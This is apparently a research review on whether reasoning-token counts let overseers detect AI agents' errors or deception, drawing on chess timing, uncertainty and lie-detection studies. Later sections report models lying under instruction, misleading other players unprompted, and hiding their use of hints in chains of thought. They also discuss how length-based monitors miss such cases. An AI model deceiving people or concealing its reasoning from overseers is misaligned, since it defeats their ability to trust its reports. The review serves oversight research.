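An observer who sees both players' clocks could judge a fast move better. A one-second reply means little if the opponent has just spent a minute and a half thinking, because the player may have been thinking then too. It is more informative if the opponent also moved instantly. An overseer of an AI agent would likewise need to count any relevant reasoning from earlier turns.

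### What 12 million human games show

Human players also vary their pace, though they don't follow a written rule. Baier and Winands cite the chess programmer Hyatt's observation that grandmasters play familiar openings quickly, think longest just after leaving them, and speed up toward the end of the game.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues tested whether people think longer when thinking is more useful in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). They analyzed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019, in formats ranging from one minute per player to half an hour or more. They left out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and the late stages of very long games.

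To measure the benefit of thinking, they had Stockfish choose a move in each position twice, first searching one level deep and then 15 levels deep. They evaluated both moves with the deep search and converted the scores into chances of winning. The benefit is the difference between those chances, which corresponds to the expected improvement in the formula for the value of computation, before subtracting the cost. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. In one example, thinking is very valuable because the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen, which lets the opponent launch a winning attack, while the deep search finds a move that prevents the attack.

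In all 11 formats, players took longer to move when thinking offered a greater benefit. When thinking could add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games, and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, than when it could add nothing. Both differences are about 1% of a player's starting time. Thinking time rose most steeply at small benefits and then leveled off.

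The effect is clear on average but weak for individual moves. Among one player's moves in a single game, the correlation between time and benefit was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. An observer could therefore conclude very little about a position from a player's long pause.

In every format, stronger players matched their time more closely to the benefit of thinking longer, although Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. They considered whether this was only because Stockfish's shallow search resembles strong players' first instincts more than weak players'. The pattern held when they replaced that search with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players.

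Players also seemed to consider what their time was worth. Russek and colleagues calculated how much a player's chances of winning fell as the clock ran down, and found that a player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking would show the same leveling off. Unlike this ideal player, real players moved at different speeds in different formats, even with the same time left and the same benefit. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each format. An AI agent could have a similar habit, in which case an overseer would need a separate baseline for each kind of task.

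### Why nearly equal moves can take so long

In the main analysis, the benefit of thinking is zero whenever a deep search confirms the player's first choice. The player doesn't know in advance whether it will, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the first impression of each move as uncertain and averages over what further thinking might reveal.

A close choice between two moves is worth thinking about for long only when the player is unsure how good the moves are. Suppose one move appears to give a 52% chance of winning and the other 50%. If each estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points, thinking adds an average of 4.7 points to the player's chance of winning, because the second move could well turn out to be better. If the estimates are accurate to within about one point, thinking adds only 0.05 points on average.

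Across all the data, the expected benefit predicted players' times better than the actual benefit did. In every format, including three- and five-minute (blitz) games, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher. Even among positions where the deep search confirmed the first choice, a higher expected benefit went with longer thinking. Russek and colleagues also mention a smaller study of professional games, in which Sunde and colleagues found that players' times were related to the gap between the best and second-best moves.

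A long delay can therefore be reasonable even when the decision turns out to have been easy. To judge whether an agent thought for too long, an overseer should consider what the agent could have known when it started, as well as whether its first idea was right.

### Could move times expose a cheat?

Lichess records the time of every move, so the site could look for players whose times don't follow the human pattern. Someone who secretly copies moves from a chess program may take about as long to copy an easy move as a hard one. The correlation between time and the benefit of thinking should then be close to zero instead of slightly positive.

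The results from Russek and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. Their data average about 21 moves per player per game. With so few moves, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.22. If honest players have a true correlation of 0.15, one game isn't enough to tell them from a cheat whose correlation is zero.

Averaging nine games reduces the chance variation to about 0.075. If the site flagged every player whose average was zero or below, it would flag about 23,000 honest players in a million. With 36 games per player, it would flag only about 32 in a million. Either way, it would miss half the cheats, because chance would push their averages above zero as often as below.

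The real error rates would probably be worse, because honest players also differ from one another. Some play at a steady rhythm or know their openings unusually well, and a slow connection might alter the move times of others. A player who consults a program only at a few critical moments could have a nearly normal pattern of move times. Move times would therefore work better as a reason to examine a player's moves than as proof of cheating.

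## Does longer thinking mean a harder problem or a wrong answer?

If an agent spends 30,000 tokens on a decision that usually takes it 5,000, the problem may be unusually hard, or the answer may be wrong. These explanations are easy to confuse because models get hard problems wrong more often. If models think longer about hard problems, long traces will contain more errors on average, even if longer attempts at the same problem are no more likely to fail. An overseer also needs to know whether length is linked to difficulty or error on tasks unlike those in the experiments, since an agent's daily work rarely resembles a mathematics test.

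### Harder problems usually get longer traces

Timing people is one way to measure a problem's difficulty without relying on a model. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025), problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. A set of visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one, took the most of both.

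The time people take matches the model's token count much more closely between kinds of problem than within one kind. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports a correlation of 0.97 between people's average time on each kind and the model's average token count. Among problems of the same kind, the average correlation is 0.57, which means that human times account for about a third of the variation in trace length. An overseer usually knows that a grid puzzle takes longer than a sum, and would rather know which of two grid puzzles was harder. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 on grid puzzles for five open-weight models.

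*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* compares sums that differ in one respect, such as whether they require carrying or include a third number. In 47 of 48 comparisons, gpt-oss models used more tokens on the harder version. This partly answers critics who doubted that length reflects difficulty at all. Vankov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that gpt-oss-120b writes lengthy reasoning even for "2 + 2 = ?", and suggested that long traces are a habit from training, but a fixed habit wouldn't make the models write more for harder sums.

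The same study tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. Across six kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.89 at low, medium and high effort. But the settings barely changed the number of tokens and made almost no difference on arithmetic. So the experiment can't show what happens when a setting strongly affects how much a model thinks, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol in *CaveBench*.

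How a model learned to reason may matter more. Developers often make smaller reasoning models by training them to imitate a larger one's reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* describes earlier experiments in which the average correlation between trace length and the time people took was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the imitators. The imitators still wrote long traces, but the length was a poorer guide to difficulty.

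In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case of imitation by training a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. The number of operations A* needs gave them an exact measure of a maze's difficulty. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were longer where A* needed more operations. On mazes from one of the other generators, this relation disappeared. They also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls, which should be trivial. It solved only 5, and on some grids it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

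Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. Their model is a poor stand-in for a commercial reasoning model. It had about 380 million parameters and learned only to copy logs, and its training data included no empty grids. Reinforcement learning should fit trace length to the problem better than copying does. Still, the experiment suggests that a long trace can also come from a task that is easy but unfamiliar.

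### Effort can fall on the hardest problems

The hardest problems don't always produce the longest traces. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. As the puzzles grew, the models used more tokens and made more mistakes. Near the size at which a model could no longer solve a puzzle at all, it began to use fewer tokens, although it usually had plenty of its token budget left. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

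Part of the drop may be reasonable. A Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes at least 4,095 moves, which the model has to write out in full, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number. Thinking hard about a puzzle has little point if the answer would barely fit in the output. But the answer's length matters less in a river-crossing puzzle, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at a version that takes only 11 moves.

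Other models kept thinking when they had almost no chance of success. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles. When the difficulty rose from normal to hard by human standards, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58% to 6%, but its average token count rose by 15%. Kimi K2's accuracy fell from 41% to 1%, and its token count rose by 40%. Qwen 3 235B solved none of the hard puzzles, and its token count barely changed.

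Results on open mathematics problems are also mixed. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems. The ten at level 0 have known solutions. The rest were unsolved when the researchers chose them, and range from level 1, probably solvable with known techniques, to level 3, where a solution would be a major breakthrough. The table shows the average number of output tokens on failed attempts, with the models at their highest effort.

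| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

The first three models used 27% to 36% fewer tokens when they failed at level 3 than when they failed at level 0. But each made only one attempt per problem and solved three of the ten at level 0, so each level 0 average comes from seven failures. From level 1 to level 3, their token use on failures fell by only 10% to 18%. GLM 5.1 had a smaller decline overall, and Kimi K2.6 had none.

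The open-weight models also changed approach more often on harder problems. Kimi K2.6 went from 1.45 changes per 1,000 tokens at level 0 to 3.41 at level 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give up on each approach sooner when a problem is very hard. In one trace, DeepSeek made several failed guesses, wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and then gave a formula that it called a guess.

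An agent facing a hopeless problem could therefore produce an ordinary token count. A monitor that flags only long traces would miss it.

### Wrong answers usually have longer traces

In all seven models that Wang and colleagues compared on HorizonMath, wrong attempts used more tokens on average than correct ones. GPT 5.6 Sol Max averaged 39,900 tokens when it was wrong and 18,400 when it was right. But models mostly solve the easier problems, so difficulty alone might explain the gap.

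*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the length of a model's reasoning predicts a wrong answer. The study covered six reasoning models, all built on the open-weight Qwen2.5, and ten datasets that included medical questions, trivia and general knowledge. For one of the models, OpenThinker2-32B, length as a sign of error had an average AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.62 on a set of graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia.

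Asking a model how confident it was worked about as well as measuring trace length, with average scores within 0.03 of each other. The two signals overlap only partly, so Devic and colleagues combined them by adding the number of standard deviations that length was above its average to the number that confidence was below its average. Suppose the traces in a batch average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An answer with a 6,000-token trace and a stated confidence of 70% scores 1 for length and 2 for low confidence, a total of 3.

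Devic and colleagues tried this on four models, ten datasets and three ways of asking for confidence. The sum beat each signal alone in 110 of the 120 combinations. An overseer can calculate it without knowing which answers were right, but needs a batch of answers to compare.

To check whether length was only a proxy for difficulty, they tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Among questions at the same level, length still predicted errors better than chance, although it tended to be less predictive on the hardest ones. This is good evidence that length reflects more than difficulty, but it isn't conclusive, because questions at the same level still differ in difficulty and GPT-4o's ratings may not match what is hard for OpenThinker2.

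Another possible cause is a quirk of training. A common reinforcement learning method called GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a 1,000-token answer but 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one, so the method favors longer answers among those that are wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. Length's average AUROC was 0.56 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.59 after the variant. The effect persisted without the division, but it was small in this model to begin with.

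### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues think length is a useful signal mainly because of its connection to forking tokens. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many plausible tokens. Forking tokens, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", are those that tend to appear at these high-entropy points, where the text could go in very different directions.

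For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 highest-entropy tokens predicted errors about as well as length did, with an average AUROC of 0.74. Counting a single well-chosen token worked nearly as well. The best token was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets, but Devic and colleagues could identify the best token only by checking which answers were wrong.

Forking tokens may predict errors because a model with many plausible ways to continue writes more and is wrong more often, or only because longer texts contain more of almost any word. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested for this effect of length with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi subtracted the part of that number that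 length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi concludes that such counts are a proxy for length.

An overseer who sees only the token count may therefore lose little by being unable to count expressions of doubt. The text can still be useful in other ways. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), for example, traces with no hedging were correct 96% of the time. But Braun, Loose and colleagues warn in *U-Space* (2026) that many measures of uncertainty implicitly rely on length, so an overseer should check that a more complicated measure beats a plain token count.

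### People give up early and models carry on

Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which removes most of the influence of difficulty. Wang wanted to separate how a solver responds to difficulty from how long it keeps trying once a problem proves hard. A person and a model might both take longer on the same problems but give up at different points.

On the grid puzzles, people who solved a given puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed. Models' failed attempts were instead about 26% longer than their successful attempts at the same puzzle. A quick failure is a familiar sign that a person gave up, so someone used to supervising people might misread a model's thinking time.

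Some of the people seem to have given up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed traces contained more hedging than successful traces of the same length.

Across all these puzzles, the models' wrong answers were typically more than twice as long as their correct ones. Between wrong and correct answers to the same puzzle, the gap was only 26%, which suggests that most of the overall difference came from harder puzzles. The gaps on HorizonMath probably have a similar explanation.

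The pattern was less consistent in two other tasks. On short stories that require physical or social intuition, the models' failed attempts were about 39% longer than their successful attempts at the same problem. The difference for people was too small to be sure of. On a task about relationships between items, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the groups separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so these results are uncertain.

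The data also include only one attempt by each model at each problem, so Wang was comparing models that failed a problem with different models that solved it. If one model tried the same problem ten times, its longer attempts might not be the ones that failed. An overseer would need repeated runs to find out.

Even if longer attempts fail more often, cutting them short might make them fail more often still. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems it answers quickly and 30% of those it thinks about for a long time. If it would have solved only 10% of the longer ones by stopping early, the extra thinking helped, even though most of those attempts still failed. Wang proposes testing this by randomly varying the model's token budget on the same problem and measuring how often it succeeds.

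### Does the signal carry over to other tasks?

To see how well length works as a signal on different tests, Althoubi collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from six open-weight models, two of them with reasoning switched both on and off, for a total of eight versions. On MATH-500, length's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, much higher than most of the scores in Devic and colleagues' study. Each version's average AUROC on the other four tests was 0.08 to 0.22 lower. In six of the eight versions, length had the largest drop of any signal Althoubi measured, and in the other two its drop was within 0.003 of the largest.

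The kind of answer a test requires explains much of the difference. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across three sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, and from 0.52 to 0.80 on two multiple-choice tests.

Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can predict whether a multiple-choice answer is correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets another 20% right by luck, so half of its correct answers are lucky. Even an ideal signal can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. It would rank every known answer above the wrong answers, but would rank lucky guesses above wrong answers only as often as chance, for an AUROC of 0.75. The same limit could affect an agent that chooses between a few actions, such as approving or rejecting a refund.

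Althoubi also disagrees with Devic and colleagues about whether reasoning training causes the link between length and error. Devic and colleagues found little or no link in the original Qwen2.5 models and a much stronger one in the reasoning models built on them. They concluded that the training fundamentally changed the relationship between length and accuracy.

On MATH-500, however, Althoubi found almost the same average AUROC with reasoning (0.872) as without it (0.878). Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, scored highest. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the reasoning models would show a stronger link, and reported that the prediction failed. Althoubi explains that hard mathematics problems require more written work, so even an ordinary model writes more when it is struggling. Many of the questions Devic and colleagues used require little work, so length varies less.

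Only the two Gemma models test Althoubi's claim against the role of training, because switching off reasoning in a Qwen3 model doesn't undo its training. The answer format also can't explain everything. Open-ended trivia questions offer no options to guess from, yet on one such set, length scored only 0.54 for Devic and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning and 0.68 after training with the variant of GRPO. The most likely explanation is that training strengthens the signal on questions that need little written work, while long calculations can produce it without such training.

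An overseer can't assume that a score from a mathematics test will apply to an agent that books travel or edits code. *SELFDOUBT* also describes trace length as inconsistent from one model to another. The overseer would therefore have to measure how well length predicts errors for the particular model and kind of task.

### What one long trace is worth

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 similar decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. An overseer flags every trace longer than 95% of the agent's correct ones, so 40 of the 800 correct decisions trigger a false alarm. The table shows roughly how many errors the overseer would catch at three levels of AUROC from the experiments, assuming token counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

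| AUROC | Where length scored about this well | Errors flagged, out of 200 | Chance that a flagged decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Graduate-level questions (Devic and colleagues) | 23 | 36% |
| 0.73 | Average of ten datasets (Devic and colleagues) | 44 | 52% |
| 0.88 | Competition mathematics (Althoubi) | 101 | 72% |

At an AUROC of 0.73, if the agent gets 20% of its decisions wrong overall, a flagged decision has a 52% chance of being wrong. That is enough to justify a second look, though almost half of the flagged decisions are correct. If the agent gets only 2% of its decisions wrong, the chance that a flagged decision is wrong falls to about 8%.

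These estimates assume that the overseer compares comparable traces. Even then, a long trace doesn't show whether the problem was hard, the task was unfamiliar, or the agent reached the right answer indirectly. The overseer could have someone check the decision, or ask the agent how confident it is, since length and stated confidence are more informative together than either is alone.

A trace of normal length is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In the middle row of the table, 156 of the 200 errors go unflagged. Failed attempts can become shorter on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, so an overseer should have important decisions on those tasks checked regardless of how long the agent thought about them.

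## Do models think longer when they deceive?

People take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and psychologists explain this with the cognitive-load hypothesis, the idea that lying takes more mental effort. For example, a liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent with what the listener already knows. If something similar applies to language models, deception should lengthen their chains of thought.

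Models think longer when someone tells them to lie, but it is much less clear that the lying itself accounts for the extra tokens. Very little evidence exists about models that deceive without being told to.

### How much longer people take to lie

*Lying Takes Time* (2017), by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, combined 114 studies in which 3,307 people in total lied and told the truth at a computer. Lies were slower by 1.05 standard deviations on average, even after a correction for journals' preference for large effects. If response times for lies and truths formed two bell curves that far apart, the AUROC would be about 0.77.

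Participants in *When deception becomes easy* took an average of 1,410 milliseconds to tell the truth and 1,577 to lie, which is 12% longer. The gap varied with how often they had been lying.

These experiments suit the measurement unusually well. The computer records exact times, participants answer as fast as they can, and researchers average many answers from each person. Verschuere, Suchotzki and a colleague recommend at least 20 lies and 20 truths. The effect nearly disappears in ordinary interviews. Two reviews of interview studies cited by Suchotzki and colleagues found differences of 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, and a third, cited in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, found 0.18. Many of the interviewers used stopwatches and asked only a few questions. In an experiment by Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017), people answered the questions they had to lie about faster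 than the others, while a control group with nothing to hide answered all the questions equally quickly.

Counting an agent's tokens is more exact than timing a person with a stopwatch, but an overseer of a working agent otherwise has the same problems as an interviewer. The agent makes each decision once, so the overseer has no matching honest decision to compare it with. The human tests that work best supply that comparison. In one study described in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, people committed a mock crime and then pressed keys to say whether they recognized words, some of which were details of the crime and others neutral. By comparing each person's response times for the two kinds of word, the researchers correctly identified 89% of the guilty participants.

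The delay was smaller, but still large, in studies that told participants to avoid detection. In a separate analysis of 17 studies, Suchotzki and colleagues found that deliberate countermeasures weaken reaction-time tests, as they weaken other lie detectors.

### Telling three models to lie

Morales and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the open-weight models Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and gpt-oss-120b. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Analytic questions asked the model to apply a stated rule to a case, descriptive questions asked about facts such as how most people define fraud, and normative questions asked what someone should do. Each type included both moral and non-moral questions.

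The system prompt assigned the model one of three roles, and the model answered every question in each role. The truth-teller was "someone who always says what is actually true", the liar always says what is false, and the "bullshitter" speaks without regard for whether a statement is true. Morales and colleagues included the bullshitter as a control and predicted that it would use the fewest tokens, because someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out or suppress it.

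The models gave the true answer at least 99.9% of the time as truth-tellers and a false one 96% to 98% of the time as liars. The researchers excluded answers that didn't fit the role. They ran the full set of questions many times and analyzed 12,600 responses from Gemma, 11,970 from gpt-oss and 6,930 from Qwen.

Their main statistical model, which they fitted separately to each language model, amounts to this:

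log(tokens) = (α + a_q) + (β_c + b_qc) + error

Here α is the typical level for truthful answers, and β_c is the average effect of role c. The terms a_q and b_qc let each question q have its own usual length and its own response to the role, so a few questions that take many tokens can't produce the result by themselves. The logarithm reduces the influence of very large token counts and turns differences into ratios. For gpt-oss, β for lying is about 0.71, so lies took about e^0.71 ≈ 2.04 times as many tokens as truths.

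The table shows how many more tokens each model used in the two untruthful roles than as a truth-teller.

| Model and questions | Lying | Disregarding the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all questions | +11% | +10% |
| Gemma, analytic | +23% | +5% |
| Gemma, descriptive | +2% (not significant) | +8% |
| Gemma, normative | +11% | +19% |
| gpt-oss, all questions | +104% | +107% |
| gpt-oss, analytic | +102% | +88% |
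| gpt-oss, descriptive | +105% | +96% |
| gpt-oss, normative | +104% | +142% |
| Qwen, all questions | +213% | +305% |

Morales and colleagues don't interpret Qwen's results by question type, because the more detailed statistical models didn't fit its data properly.

Lies took longer than truths in all three models and on every type of question, except for Gemma on descriptive questions. Morales and colleagues suggest that these questions needed too few steps for a difference to show. Moral subject matter doesn't seem to cause the difference, at least in gpt-oss, where lies took 1.92 to 2.10 times as long as truths on four kinds of moral question and 2.29 times as long on non-moral ones.

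The table understates the effect in Gemma because it includes only responses with some reasoning. Gemma answered without reasoning 28.4% of the time as a truth-teller, but only 5.8% of the time as a liar and 8.2% when disregarding the truth.

The prediction about the third role was wrong. Disregarding the truth always took more tokens than telling it, and in Qwen it took 29% more tokens than lying.

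### Is it the lie or the role?

The failed prediction is a serious problem for the cognitive-load explanation, and the models' answers make it worse. As a bullshitter, gpt-oss chose the correct option 76% of the time, yet it used about twice as many tokens as it did when told to be truthful. If its correct answers had taken no longer than in the truth-teller role, the other 24% would have needed about five times as many tokens as a typical truthful answer. It is far more likely that the role itself lengthened the reasoning.

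Excerpts from the chains of thought support this. Qwen wrote, "If I am a bullshitter, do I answer correctly?" It also considered whether the liar role was a test of its safety guidelines. The prompt also told the model to think carefully, step by step, which conflicts with a bullshitter's indifference to the truth, and gpt-oss remarked on this conflict. A model in the truth-teller role doesn't have to resolve these questions, because it would normally tell the truth anyway.

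The control was also flawed because Gemma, as a bullshitter, chose the correct option only 11.9% of the time, well below the 25% that random choice would give. It must often have identified the right answer and avoided it, so some of its supposedly indifferent answers were lies.

Other excerpts do fit the cognitive-load hypothesis. When lying, the models typically worked out the true answer, ruled it out, and then chose among the remaining three. Sometimes they ranked the false options by how convincing they were. But Morales and colleagues picked the excerpts as illustrations and didn't count how often each kind of reasoning occurred. They also suggest that honesty training creates resistance that a model has to reason its way past, which would fit the finding in *Think Before You Lie* (2026) that reasoning tends to make models more honest.

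Research on people gives another reason for caution. In *Telling Lies* (2013), Williams, Bott and colleagues showed participants a colored square and had them either name its color or claim it was another one. Lying slowed people more when they were told to lie than when they chose to, and more when they had more than one possible lie. Morales and colleagues' models were under instruction and always had three false answers to choose from, so both conditions favored a large effect. The effect may be smaller when an agent chooses to hide a mistake and need only say that the tests passed.

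The most useful control would have the model go through the steps of lying without deceiving anyone. An experimenter could openly ask, "Which of these statements is false?" The model would have to find the true statement, exclude it and choose among the rest, as a liar does, but the user would get the answer they wanted. Another control would have the model play a strange role without saying anything false, perhaps as an eccentric who always tells the truth. If lies took longer than both controls, deception would be a much better explanation for the extra time. The experiment also needs a condition with no role, to show how much the liar role lengthens reasoning and whether the truth-teller role shortens it.

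Even these controls would not cover a model with its own reason to deceive, which has no assigned role to interpret and may have no resistance to lying to overcome. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be dishonest might spend little effort on a lie. A similar problem affects detectors that look inside a model. Anthropic cites tests in which lie detectors that worked on one type of lie failed on another, and mentions the hypothesis that detectors trained on artificial lies learn the wrong features.

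### From an average difference to a single answer

An overseer has to judge one answer at a time, and a large average difference may not be enough for that. Morales and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in different roles and say that detecting individual lies remains untested. How well detection would work depends on how much honest answers vary in token count.

The table gives rough estimates based on the assumption that counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread for lies and truths. About two thirds of counts are within a factor of two of the typical count in the middle column, and within a factor of four in the last column.

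| Model (tokens for a lie ÷ tokens for a truth) | AUROC, spread of a factor of two | AUROC, spread of a factor of four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1.11) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss (2.04) | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen (3.13) | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The wider spread is probably more realistic for an agent with varied work. Even within competition mathematics, DeepSeek-R1's average thinking length differed more between simple problems and the hardest ones than gpt-oss's did between telling the truth and lying.

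Suppose an overseer is monitoring a model like gpt-oss, which has the more favorable spread, and 100 of its 10,000 answers are lies. An alarm that flags every answer above the length exceeded by only 5% of honest answers would catch about 27 lies and wrongly flag 495 honest answers, so about one in 19 flagged answers would be a lie.

An overseer who can measure only total response time would do worse if the model runs on a remote service. Response time correlated with the number of reasoning tokens at 0.97 or higher for the two models that Morales and colleagues ran on their own machines, but at 0.78 for gpt-oss, which they accessed over the internet.

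### Lies that no one asked for

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) studied models that had a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. In their main game, a model secretly chooses A or B and sends a message to another player, who then also chooses A or B. The model gets 20 points if the choices match, and the other player gets them if the choices differ. A model that chose A therefore gains by persuading the other player that it chose B. The prompt told the model to earn as many points as possible and didn't mention lying.

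All 18 models in the study misrepresented their choice at least some of the time. Four were reasoning models: two versions of gpt-oss, Magistral Small and a Qwen3 model. In an unplanned analysis, Taylor and Bergen found that all four wrote significantly longer chains of thought, measured in words, when they went on to mislead the other player.

Taylor and Bergen's result is the best available evidence that unprompted deception takes longer, and it avoids the problem of the strange role. But it doesn't show that lying caused the extra reasoning. A model that works out what the other player will believe has more to write than one that just reports its move, and it is also more likely to notice that lying would help it. So the long reasoning might have led to the lie. After adjusting for length, Taylor and Bergen found only mixed evidence that words such as "mislead" and "trick" were more frequent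 in chains of thought that preceded a lie. They suggest that training a model to be honest may conflict with training it to reason well, which could cause overthinking.

The type of game could matter too. The experiment included cooperative games and one in which every outcome was worth nothing. Taylor and Bergen compare the lengths of the chains of thought by model and by whether the model misled the other player, but not by game. If competitive games both require more thought and lead to more lies, models would think longer when they lie even if lying itself took no effort.

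The study's condition in which the other player chooses first would make a good control, because the model's message can't affect the result. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often when the message could make a difference. If false messages took longer to produce than true ones only when they could influence the other player, the extra time would probably be related to deceiving rather than merely to saying something false.

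That kind of comparison would also help meet the standard proposed in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). The paper argues that to call deception self-initiated, researchers must show that the model chose its output partly because it would mislead someone, and that the deceptive goal is the model's own. It criticizes an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who asked models whether one entity could contact another under a set of rules and interpreted lopsided errors as a sign of hidden intentions. Such errors don't show that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Neither does a long chain of thought before them, since wrong answers tend to have longer traces anyway.

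The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. *LH-Deception* (2025) found that models that needed more rounds of interaction to complete their tasks also deceived more, with a correlation of 0.72. It attributes this largely to competence. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished most tasks on the first attempt, while DeepSeek models often needed many more rounds and so had more chances to deceive. The study counted rounds, not reasoning tokens, but an overseer who compared total tokens per task could have the same problem.

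### When a model hides a hint

Some experiments test a milder kind of concealment, in which a model uses information without mentioning it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option or fake metadata that contained the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

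The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that admitted it. This is surprising because copying an answer saves work, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* relies on loopholes usually taking less reasoning to exploit than the task takes to do. In a related experiment that rewarded models for following wrong hints, the models often wrote false justifications for the hinted answer, which could take a lot of text.

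Question difficulty could also explain the result. Anthropic reports that models tended to admit using hints less often on harder questions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so chains of thought that omit the hint would tend to be longer even if concealment required no effort. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the lengths of chains of thought that admit the hint and ones that omit it on the same question.

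Later tests on more models haven't found the same pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with similar but more explicit hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Models that reasoned at greater length did not consistently acknowledge hints more or less often. OLMo-3-7B-Think used a median of 3,818 reasoning tokens and acknowledged the hint 56.9% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b used a median of 951 and acknowledged it 84.9% of the time. These figures compare different models, so they can't show whether a given model writes more when it conceals a hint.

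*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares individual responses, using 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models followed a misleading hint. The median length was 4,832 tokens when the model mentioned the hint in both its reasoning and its answer, 4,276 when it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning, and 4,348 when it mentioned it in neither. The responses that hid something were, if anything, slightly shorter. The difference between the first two groups corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53, and it disappeared when responses were compared within each model. About 6.5% of all responses were cut off at an output limit, so some differences among the longest may be missing.

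Young's results may differ from those of Chen and colleagues because of the models, the wording of the hints or how each study decided what counted as an admission. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate in the earlier study. Young's two classification methods also gave different overall rates, 69.7% and 82.6%. If a change of method moves many responses from one group to the other, it can easily change which group has the longer responses.

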